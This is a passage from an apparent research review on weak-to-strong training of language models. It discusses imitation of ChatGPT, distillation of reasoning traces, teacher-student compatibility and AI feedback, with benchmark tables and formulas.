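The 545 bytes are some evidence for the hypothesis. A short prompt can't teach a model arithmetic from scratch, so Olmo 3 32B must have already known nearly everything it needed to score 72%. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers similar evidence, finding that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully tuned version.

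A critic can argue from the rest of the curve that instruction tuning teaches more than format. Olmo 3 7B needed hundreds of kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score. No program raised the base version of SmolLM3 above 58.4%, while its tuned version reached 82.8%. That tuning used about 150 gigabytes of data, far more than is needed to teach a model how to lay out an answer.

Both readings are possible because the definition requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a threshold for either. They also rely on this flexibility in their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, where they accept that a few examples do not bring a model to its best score but say that the last few points on a task may take a lot of information even when a good score takes very little. This reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard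 to refute.

A small number of bits also doesn't show that the bits describe a format. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a simplified learner that doesn't know which of many possible rules applies to a task. An example that fits only one of a million equally likely rules identifies the rule and removes about 20 bits of uncertainty. The rule could equally be "answer in one word" or a method of calculation that the model already has.

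### Out of reach or just unlikely

These disputes confuse whether a base model can produce a behavior at all with how likely it is to do so. Li and Liu (2026) separate the two questions in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so they define its accessible support as the set of behaviors it can produce within a realistic number of attempts. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviors already in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviors to the set.

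When training keeps a model close to where it started, Li and Liu describe the result as a reweighting:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-E(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the base model's probability *p*₀ for each response *y* to a prompt *x* by a factor that depends on *E*, which is low when the response fits the training signal well, and *β*, which limits how far the model moves. Suppose a base model gives the right answer with probability 0.01 and a common wrong one with probability 0.5. The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one if training favors it by a factor of more than 50. If the right answer started at one in a trillion, the factor would have to exceed 500 billion.

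Li and Liu argue that base models already readily produce many forms of instruction following and format control. They also argue that supervised tuning can elicit existing behaviors or create new ones, depending on what the demonstrations contain. Their paper reports no experiments, but it suggests a test in which the base model is sampled many times to see whether a correct answer ever appears.

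Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, ran this kind of test on competition mathematics. They gave each model 224 attempts at every problem, spread over the original wording, paraphrases, versions with changed numbers and translations. On 40 problems from the AMC, the easier of two American competitions, the base versions of Qwen3 4B and 8B solved 100% and 98% at least once. Training could make correct solutions more frequent, but there were almost no unsolved problems left for it to make solvable. On 60 problems from the harder AIME, the base models solved 47% and 55% at least once. After training on tens of thousands of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, they solved 77% and 83%.

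Luck probably doesn't explain the increase. The base 4B model gave 26 different answers in 48 attempts at a typical problem, so it had more chances to hit the right one by accident than the trained model, which gave about eight. It is less clear whether the result counts against the hypothesis. DeepSeek-R1's solutions run to thousands of tokens, and working at that length is arguably a format too, even if it lets a model solve problems it otherwise could not.

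### What a weak teacher needs to supply

To answer everyday questions, adopt a suitable tone and refuse requests, a strong base model mostly needs to learn format, which a weaker model's demonstrations can teach. The same is probably true of translation between major languages, given how much a 500-byte program improved it.

Chen and colleagues came close to testing this when they transferred only the format from a small model to a larger one. They learned a rule that uses Llama 2 7B's highest-ranked tokens to predict how chat training shifts its token scores, then applied the rule to the 13B base model. The 13B model's rate of harmful responses fell from 80% to zero, and its share of truthful, informative answers rose from 23% to 55%. Its mathematics score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, while the same rule brought the 7B base model only to 11.1%, so the larger model added ability of its own. But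 it still scored below the 7B chat model's 23.0%, which makes the performance gap recovered about −0.66, with the 13B chat model's 32.4% as the ceiling. The 13B base model scored 17.7% with the URIAL prompt, so transferring the format worked about as well as prompting.

School mathematics falls in between. Much of what a base model lacks is the habit of writing out the steps, and a weak teacher can demonstrate that even if its arithmetic is unreliable. Learning this habit is likely to close more of the gap for a stronger student, as with Olmo 3 32B.

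Problems like those in the AIME are different, because the base model seems unable to solve many of them and a weak teacher can't write the solutions either. Sometimes the student has all the component skills but fails to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found with small models and artificial tasks that reinforcement learning could fail in this situation, because the model never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of demonstrations of the combination fixed this. A weak teacher could provide such demonstrations, but only for combinations it can manage itself.

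Learning the format helps least when the student lacks the facts. Raghavendra and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. Training it on the questions and answers raised its accuracy from 8% to 65%. If tuning can add true statements to a model this easily, it can presumably add a weak teacher's false statements too.

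## What weaker models gained by copying stronger chatbots

In early 2023, several research groups tried to build capable chatbots cheaply by fine-tuning LLaMA, which Meta had just released, on responses from OpenAI's much stronger chatbots. Researchers call these imitation models, meaning weaker models trained on the outputs of a stronger, usually proprietary one. The developers of one, Vicuna, estimated that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the technology industry came to believe that proprietary models would soon have no advantage.

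Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained weaker student models on a stronger teacher's responses, the reverse of training a strong model on weak demonstrations. The experiment is still relevant to that case because it helps distinguish between what a student learns from its teacher's responses and what it has to supply itself.

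### Copying ChatGPT

The researchers trained three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They collected most of the training data from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. The data included about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and went through it once.

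The researchers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts. About 70 crowd workers saw pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the better one or called them equal. GPT-4 also judged responses to the same prompts. The researchers ran three tests with right answers as well: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (questions about short facts found in Wikipedia) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs). The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added tests on school mathematics and news summaries.

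Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, though their ratings leveled off quickly as the training data grew. But the imitation models scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower, on MMLU, Natural Questions, HumanEval and school mathematics, regardless of the amount of training data.

The models did learn how ChatGPT writes. Gudibande and colleagues compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's on the same prompts. For a rough upper limit on similarity, they also compared ChatGPT's responses with a second set it wrote for those prompts.

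| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

After 150 million tokens, the imitation model's responses resembled ChatGPT's on these measures almost as closely as ChatGPT's responses resembled each other. The model had fully copied ChatGPT's tone by 20 million tokens, but its use of lists kept improving after that. The imitation models also wrote less toxic text than their base models because they had learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. This fits a later finding by Chen and colleagues that changing only a model's output layer accounts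 for nearly all of the increase in refusals from chat training.

### Broad and narrow imitation

The conversations covered a very wide range of requests. Gudibande and colleagues call training on such data broad imitation, and compare it with imitating ChatGPT on a single task. For Natural Questions, they gave ChatGPT five sample questions with short answers, asked for more of the same kind, and repeated this until they had 6,000 pairs. For news summaries, they had ChatGPT summarize 200,000 online posts. The summary score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference. Gudibande and colleagues report these results:

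| Training data | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B | Summaries, 7B | Summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| The task only | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT's own score | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, training on the broad data widened the gap to ChatGPT by 7 points for the smaller model and 5 for the larger. Training on the narrow data, a far smaller set, closed 36% of the gap for the smaller model and 64% for the larger. The researchers conclude that copying one specific behavior is much more feasible than copying ChatGPT's abilities as a whole.

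The narrow data probably taught the model how to format its answers rather than facts. Natural Questions covers topics from baseball to cartoon characters, and 6,000 pairs can contain only a tiny part of that. A response counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly, so a model has to give a name or a date and nothing more. The narrow data consisted entirely of answers like that. The broad data consisted of conversational answers, and a full-sentence reply can be marked wrong even when it contains the right name. The researchers also suspect a mismatch between the conversational style of the data and the style of the tests.

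The summaries support this reading. The researchers describe the gain from broad data as slight, but it closed 37% of the 7B model's gap to ChatGPT, and the narrow data added only half a point more. The article contains everything a summary needs, so a base model mainly has to learn to write a short summary and then stop, which broad imitation could teach.

A better base model helped more than extra imitation data. With the same narrow data, the 13B model scored 5 points higher than the 7B model on Natural Questions, although the untuned models were only 3 points apart. Scores on the other tests also rose steadily with the size of the base model, as did ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4. Size was only a proxy for quality here, since GPT-2 is also older and was pretrained on different data, but the larger of the two LLaMA models still did better than the smaller one.

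Gudibande and colleagues attribute these results to pretraining. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and an imitation dataset roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set could not make up the difference. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that only a better base model or an "unwieldy amount of imitation data" could close the gap with the methods of the time. In the conference version, they wrote more cautiously that adding imitation data alone would not be enough.

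### Why the judges missed the errors

One prompt asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. ChatGPT and the imitation model both opened with an overview, listed several differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right. The imitation model wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. Actor-critic methods are defined by having one. Gudibande and colleagues judged the imitation model's whole answer wrong.

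A rater would have needed to know some reinforcement learning to notice. The crowd workers were not experts, and they were asked to judge overall quality rather than check facts. The researchers had also left out prompts about code because crowd workers could not review them reliably. That was sensible, but it removed some of the requests where a fluent wrong answer is easiest to expose, since running a program shows whether it works.

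Ignorance explains less of GPT-4's ratings, since GPT-4 could presumably have explained REINFORCE correctly. It favored ChatGPT somewhat more often than the crowd workers did, but its ratings of the imitation models also stayed flat as the imitation data grew and rose with the size of the base model. Feuer and colleagues later found that model judges weight style above factuality, which is a likely reason for this pattern. If a judge bases its ratings mostly on tone and layout, an imitation model can get a higher rating without getting more answers right.

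The same split appears in much stronger models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives scores for several stages of DeepSeek's reasoning model. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, while another version, Dev1, learned from a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Dev1 scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the responses, and R1-Zero scored 53.6. But R1-Zero scored higher on AIME 2024 (77.9% to 59.0%) and on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (30.3% to 17.8%). R1-Zero had been through far more training on problems with checkable answers, so the conversational examples do not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer choosing between the two by win rate would have picked the model that was less accurate on AIME and SimpleQA.

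### Reasoning traces

The imitation data of 2023 consisted of finished answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A student model trained on this reasoning can copy the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. In *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a base model on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1 and reported better results than o1-preview on hard mathematics. DeepSeek then trained a range of smaller models on 800,000 of R1's responses and released them.

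*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such data works. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions, teachers and answers, and used the results to build a set of 1.2 million reasoning traces: 850,000 on mathematics, 250,000 on code and 100,000 on science. The teacher was QwQ-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The table compares this student with students trained on the project's earlier data sets. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

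| Data set | Traces | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (2023–24) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 | 36.2 | 24.6 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7 | 27.4 | 31.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3 | 38.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7 | 56.3 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3 | 64.5 | 53.7 |

These are gains in capability by any ordinary standard. The average over 12 tests rose from 24.0 to 55.3, and the tests have right answers, so a better tone could not have raised the scores. The amount of data mattered a great deal. The smallest set barely helped with mathematics and made the student worse at programming. The recipe also improved from one set to the next, which must explain most of the gain between the last two sets, since the number of traces hardly grew. But scores also rose when Guha and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and went from 316 to 31,600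 traces. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) also found that adding traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised scores, even when the researchers chose them at random.

Newer students have gone further. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a student with only 4 billion parameters scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025 after learning from a much larger teacher. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) say that training on a strong model's reasoning traces is now the standard way to build a capable small model. They had one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning switched on and off, so that only the kind of response differed. The traces were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary responses, so a developer could use the same compute to train a larger model on the ordinary ones. Compared with that alternative,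 training on traces was worthwhile only on open-ended tasks and for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

### New ability or better use of the old

Higher scores alone do not show whether the traces created a capability or only elicited one. Like Li, Zhu and colleagues, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to find out by giving each model many attempts at every problem, in this case up to 256. If *p* is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

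$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to the model's ordinary score, but it has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts.

One comparison used two students of the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DeepSeek trained one of them on 800,000 responses from R1. That student solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512 attempts. The gap is four problems out of 30, but the pattern was similar on a larger set of problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter student.

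Kim and colleagues trained the other student themselves, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. QwQ-32B supplied up to four correct solutions to each. They intended these solutions to teach a way of reasoning but little new mathematics. The student's accuracy on a standard test rose from 60% to 68%, but it did not solve a wider range of problems than the base model when both were given many attempts. Of 18 problems that the base model had solved one to four times in 256 attempts, this student never solved seven, and DeepSeek's student never solved two.

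Kim and colleagues conclude that a student can solve new problems only when the teacher's responses contain new knowledge. The experiment does not quite establish that, because their student was trained on at most 30,000 responses and DeepSeek's on 800,000, which could explain some of the difference. The result does show that a strong teacher's solutions can raise accuracy by about eight points without making any more problems solvable.

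Another of their experiments used a teacher that had started as the same base model as the student. Reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's score on the mathematics test from 62.6% to 74.8%. Training the base model on this teacher's correct solutions raised its score to 74.2%, while training it on its own correct solutions raised it to only 63.4%. So the teacher's solutions contained something that the student's did not, but a student with the same pretraining could learn nearly all of it from solutions to 7,500 problems.

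### How much of the 2023 conclusion is left

The reasoning results refute the strong version of the 2023 conclusion, that imitation teaches a small model style but doesn't improve the capabilities it got from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues thought companies had only moderate reason to worry about being copied. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper, describes copying a proprietary model's reasoning traces as a cheap way to replicate the best performance.

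A weaker version of the conclusion still holds, because the successful students differ from those of 2023 in ways that Gudibande and colleagues had already identified as important. The newer students' training data is narrow, covering mathematics, code and science, and the tests cover the same subjects. There is also far more data. Even at 2,000 tokens per trace, the 1.2 million traces in OpenThoughts3 would total 2.4 billion tokens, 16 times the largest set used in the 2023 study. Finally, the base models are better. Guha and colleagues' student solved 71% of the competition-style mathematics problems in MATH500 before it was trained on any traces.

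There is still little evidence that imitation can transfer broad factual knowledge. None of the main tests in these studies measures recall of isolated facts, as Natural Questions does. The closest is the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, on which the score of Guha and colleagues' student fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Scores on GPQA Diamond more than doubled, but those questions need reasoning as well as knowledge, and the starting score of 24.6% was about what a model would get by guessing among four options.

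Students can still copy the form of reasoning without gaining its benefits. Models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning write more on problems that take people longer to solve. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that students trained on these models' traces lose much of this correspondence and become wordy without adjusting their effort to the problem. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), students with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters learned from a stronger model's traces to argue about scientific questions. Without further training, they tended to produce reasoning that was correct in form but shallow.

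How a reasoning trace is written can matter more than the ability of the model that wrote it. Guha and colleagues found QwQ-32B a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on another science test. *TraceForge* (2026) gave students the same answers from a recent OpenAI model, paired with reasoning written in one of two styles. With reasoning in the style of the student's own model family, the student scored about 59% and 60% on two programming tests. With generic, numbered explanations, it scored 4% and 7%. Scores that low probably mean the student had stopped writing usable programs at all, so training on the wrong format can hide nearly all of a model's coding ability.

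### From weak students to strong ones

Gudibande and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that light tuning only trains it to use that knowledge. Zhou and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in the same month. If 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses could not give LLaMA what ChatGPT knew, a similar amount of LLaMA's responses should not erase what a much stronger base model knows, so a weaker teacher need not limit the stronger model. Gudibande and colleagues did not test this implication.

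They recommend imitation data for developers who already have a strong base model and want to avoid paying people to write demonstrations. They also expect that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's persona. In both cases, the base model already has the capability and learns the format from the other model's outputs.

Yet they also write that the target model's capabilities roughly cap those of its imitators. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly says that a teacher imposes a performance ceiling on its student, and *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) says that the student inherits its teacher's ceiling. In the latter study, very small student models learned to summarize text from one of two teachers, which scored 88.6 and 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9 respectively, and the second did no better than the same model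 without the training, which scored about 56. Both students scored more than 11 points below their teachers, so the teachers' scores were not what limited them.

If a weak student can't surpass its teacher, that means only that it can't learn what isn't in the demonstrations. A strong student already scores higher than its teacher, so the same limit would apply only if training made it worse. The strong-to-weak experiments don't show that this happens, because in nearly all of them the student started well below the teacher.

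The losses on Natural Questions are a better reason for caution. The 7B model fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model from 20 to 15, even though their teacher, ChatGPT, scored 31. Learning ChatGPT's facts would have raised the scores, so the drop must have come from some other effect of the training, such as the conversational format. Training a strong student on a weak teacher's responses could cause the same loss, and the teacher's factual errors would add to it. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that training a model to state what it does not know teaches it to guess. That danger should be smaller here, because a weak teacher knows little that a strong student does not.

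A model may keep its knowledge despite a drop of this kind. After producing Dev1 with the conversational examples, DeepSeek trained it further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic, and its SimpleQA score rose from 17.8% to 28.2%. This training is very unlikely to have taught Dev1 many facts, so it probably had the facts already and failed to produce them. If the same is true of a strong model trained on weak demonstrations, it could score well below its prompted baseline even though most of its ability was recoverable.

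That reassurance depends on the tuning being light. Experiments with reasoning traces show that a large, focused data set can change a model a great deal. If a million good solutions can teach a small model to solve competition problems, the same number of poor solutions might teach a large model poor methods. A strong student also may not improve on the reasoning it copies. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired teachers and students of many sizes and found that traces from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Thinking model could be ineffective for training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

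## Untuned base models trained on weaker models' responses

Four scores are needed to measure how much performance a strong base model loses by learning from a weak teacher: the teacher's own, the student's after training, the prompted baseline and the strong ceiling. Several studies have trained strong base models on weaker models' responses, but few report all four. Most were done to find cheap training data, so there was little reason to measure how much of the teacher's weakness the student copies.

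### Small teachers with larger students

Xu and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They fine-tuned each base model for two epochs on each teacher's 100,000 responses and measured its win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The five main base models have between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and most of the teachers are larger. But three teachers have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and each is smaller than some of the base models trained on its responses. An appendix adds a larger base model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on responses from 11 of the teachers.

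The study reports only the students' scores, not the teacher's own score, the prompted baseline or the ceiling. Its tables allow rough substitutes for the teacher's score and the ceiling. Each of the three small teachers is the chat version of a base model that was also a student. When that base model trains on its own chat version's responses, it should end up close to the teacher's level, so its score can replace the teacher's. The student's best score with any teacher can replace the ceiling. One published score allows a check on the first substitute. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports 13.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.8% on Arena-Hard for the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B, while the substitute gives 14.8% and 24.8%. The substitute is close on the first test and too low on the second, though the two groups may have run the tests differently.

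In each cell below, the first number is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the second is the win rate on Arena-Hard, both in percent.

| Teacher | Teacher (substitute) | Student | Student | Student's best with any teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.7 / 1.0 | Gemma 2 2B | 1.9 / 0.9 | 13.9 / 12.9 |
| | | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 / 0.6 | 10.6 / 10.9 |
| | | Qwen2.5 3B | 2.5 / 2.1 | 16.4 / 24.8 |
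| | | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 2.0 / 0.9 | 17.8 / 12.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.9 / 12.9 | Llama 3.2 3B | 7.5 / 9.0 | 10.6 / 10.9 |
| | | Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6 / 11.8 | 16.4 / 24.8 |
| | | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 10.4 / 10.7 | 17.8 / 12.2 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 / 15.6 | 29.7 / 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 14.8 / 24.8 | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 9.2 / 8.3 | 17.8 / 12.2 |
| | | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 / 15.9 | 29.7 / 30.9 |

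Qwen2 1.5B was the worst teacher for all four of its larger students, on both tests. These students scored about as low as the 1.5B base model did after training on the same responses. Their extra ability added almost nothing, and performance gap recovered (PGR) is close to zero in all four cases. Each student scored at least six times as high on AlpacaEval 2 with its best teacher. The missing prompted baseline matters less here than usual, because a base model with a good prompt could not score much lower than 1% to 3%.

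This is the clearest sign in the study that a strong student can take on a teacher's weakness, but it doesn't show which weakness, because both tests rely on a model's preferences and don't check facts. The students may have learned to make mistakes, or just to give thin, badly organized answers. Xu and colleagues also had every teacher always write its most probable next token, which can make small models repeat themselves, so some demonstrations may have been faulty for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

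Gemma 2 2B is small but not weak at chat. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists its Chatbot Arena rating as 1126, slightly above the 1116 of a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The three students with 3 or 4 billion parameters all ended up below its substitute score. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it on both tests, with a PGR of roughly 0.25 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.15 on Arena-Hard. Its AlpacaEval 2 score was also higher than the 15.4% it reached when trained on responses from the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. But on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, Gemma 2 2B was narrowly the worst of Llama 3.1 8B's 11 teachers.

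With Qwen2.5 3B as the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B fell short of the teacher's published scores on both tests. But it is doubtful that this teacher was the weaker model. On Arena-Hard, no teacher brought Llama 3.1 8B up to the 33.8% that Qwen2.5 3B's chat model scores. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B could reach 29.7%, about twice the teacher's score, but scored only 11.5% after training on the teacher's responses.

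The student's size mattered when the teacher was decent. Trained on Gemma 2 2B's responses, Llama 3.2 3B scored 7.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.1%, a difference that only the student's own ability can explain. There was no such trend with Qwen2 1.5B's responses. Demonstrations seem to need some minimum quality before a stronger student can benefit more from them than a weaker one, but one very poor teacher is weak evidence for a threshold.

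### The Larger Models' Paradox

Xu and colleagues are better known for a result about teachers larger than their students, which they call the Larger Models' Paradox. Within a family of models, the larger teacher is often no better than a medium-sized one, and sometimes worse. All five main students scored higher on both tests when trained on responses from the 7-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-3 than on responses from the 14-billion-parameter version. On Arena-Hard, every student scored between 1.3 and 3.8 points higher with Qwen2 7B as the teacher than with Qwen2 72B.

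Other examples are less convincing than they sound. Xu and colleagues say that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is a better teacher than the 405-billion-parameter one, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was under 0.4 points for four students, and the fifth did better with the larger teacher. When the researchers trained one student on four random samples of the same data, its score on that test varied by 1.4 points. The largest Qwen2.5 teacher, with 72 billion parameters, beat all the smaller ones on AlpacaEval 2 for all six students.

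Nearly all the teachers in these comparisons, including the smaller ones that did well, are larger than the students. The paradox therefore suggests that a teacher can be too advanced for a small student, but not that a teacher can be less able than its student without hurting the student's performance.

To explain the paradox, Xu and colleagues propose that teacher and student have to be compatible. They compare a large teacher's response to a college textbook, which may be excellent but too hard for a child at primary school. The base model's loss on the teacher's responses, before any tuning, serves as their measure of compatibility. A low loss means that the base model already finds such text fairly probable. They combine this loss with the quality of the responses in a compatibility-adjusted reward:

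$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here *r* is the average score that the responses get from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. *L* is the base model's average loss on the responses, and *β* controls how much the loss counts. Xu and colleagues set *β* to 3. If one teacher's responses have an average reward of 12 and a loss of 0.8, their CAR is 12/3.4, or about 3.5. If a second teacher's responses have a lower reward of 10, but the base model predicts them more easily, with a loss of 0.5, their CAR is 10/2.5, or 4.0. The second teacher is therefore the better choice by this measure.

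Developers could use CAR to choose a teacher without first training on every candidate's responses. Averaged over the five students, CAR's ranking of the teachers had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by the students' actual scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But ranking the teachers by reward alone gave 0.87. With a smaller reward model, the correlation was about 0.80 with or without the compatibility adjustment. Compatibility seems to help a little at best, and most of the prediction comes from how good the responses are.

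A weak teacher's responses may well be compatible with a strong base model, which can easily predict simple text. Xu and colleagues point out that compatibility isn't enough, since a teacher could give simple but poor answers to every question. In their formula, a loss of zero removes the penalty but can't raise CAR above the reward.

The researchers also varied the quality of the demonstrations while keeping the same teacher, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It wrote five responses to each instruction, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers then trained students on either the best responses or the worst.

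| Student | Training responses | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | best of five | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| | worst of five | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| | most probable response | 16.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | best of five | 13.8 | 21.0 |
| | worst of five | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| | most probable response | 13.8 | 19.4 |

Students trained on the worst responses scored about 1 to 3 points lower than those trained on the best. One model wrote both sets, so they probably differ much less in tone and layout than responses from two different models would, and the students seem to have picked up some of the quality of individual answers. The effect is small compared with the gap between a good teacher and Qwen2 1.5B. On AlpacaEval 2, students trained on the best responses also did no better than those trained on the teacher's single most probable response.

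### When the stronger teacher wins

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues found a large advantage for stronger teachers. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts that people had given ChatGPT, with the original GPT-3.5 responses, and had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, on each set of responses. They tested the trained models on the original AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses with those of an early instruction-tuned GPT-3.

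Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI feedback is worth the extra work. In that method, a base model (the student) first learns from demonstrations. A critic model then compares pairs of responses, and further training moves the student towards the ones the critic prefers. For students that had learned from GPT-3.5, feedback from GPT-4 raised win rates by more than 10 points for every base model except Llama 7B. But base models trained only on GPT-4's own responses did at least as well, and feedback added little to students that had begun with those responses. The researchers conclude that feedback had mainly made up for a weaker teacher.

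Llama 7B improved quickly with the first GPT-3.5 responses, but training on responses to all the prompts helped hardly more than training on responses to a tenth of them. The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict this if the student had finished learning the format. But if a student could learn only format, the much better results with GPT-4's responses would have to come from better formatting. The study has no test with right answers that could settle this.

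The judges may also have biased the results, because a judge may favor responses that resemble its own. When GPT-4 was the stronger teacher, it also judged the results, and Claude judged the students that had learned from Claude. Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a teacher, for Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B and with a different set of instructions, and it came last of seven teachers. The student scored 6.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4's responses and 16.1% with those of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They suspect that GPT-4's responses were shorter than the judge favors, although the reported score is supposed to correct for length. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Sharma and colleagues compared GPT-4 only with older proprietary models. Together, they show that a stronger teacher doesn't always produce students that win more often.

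This study is at best indirect evidence about weak teachers. It reports neither the teachers' own scores nor a prompted baseline, and nothing in it suggests that GPT-3.5 was weaker than any of its students. The score from training on GPT-4's responses could serve as a ceiling. The most useful result here is that students of GPT-3.5 came close to students of GPT-4 after feedback, so learning from the weaker teacher had not permanently limited them.

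The same study includes a small experiment in which a stronger model learned from comparisons that included a weaker model's responses. Mistral 7B normally trained on pairs in which it had written one of the two responses, and reached a win rate of 71.1%. With Llama 7B's responses in place of its own, it reached 68.5%. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. In this kind of training, the base model mattered far more than which model had written the responses, perhaps because the model learns which response is better rather than simply copying a weak one.

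### Equal strength and hidden ability

A model can also be trained on its own responses, a case that falls between weak and strong teachers. The best-known example is *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which prompted GPT-3 with a small set of human-written examples to produce new instructions and responses, then trained GPT-3 on them. Performance gap recovered (PGR) isn't useful here, because the teacher and student are the same model. The data also can't contain facts that GPT-3 didn't already have, apart from those in the human-written examples. Any gains must therefore come mostly from format or from using existing abilities more reliably.

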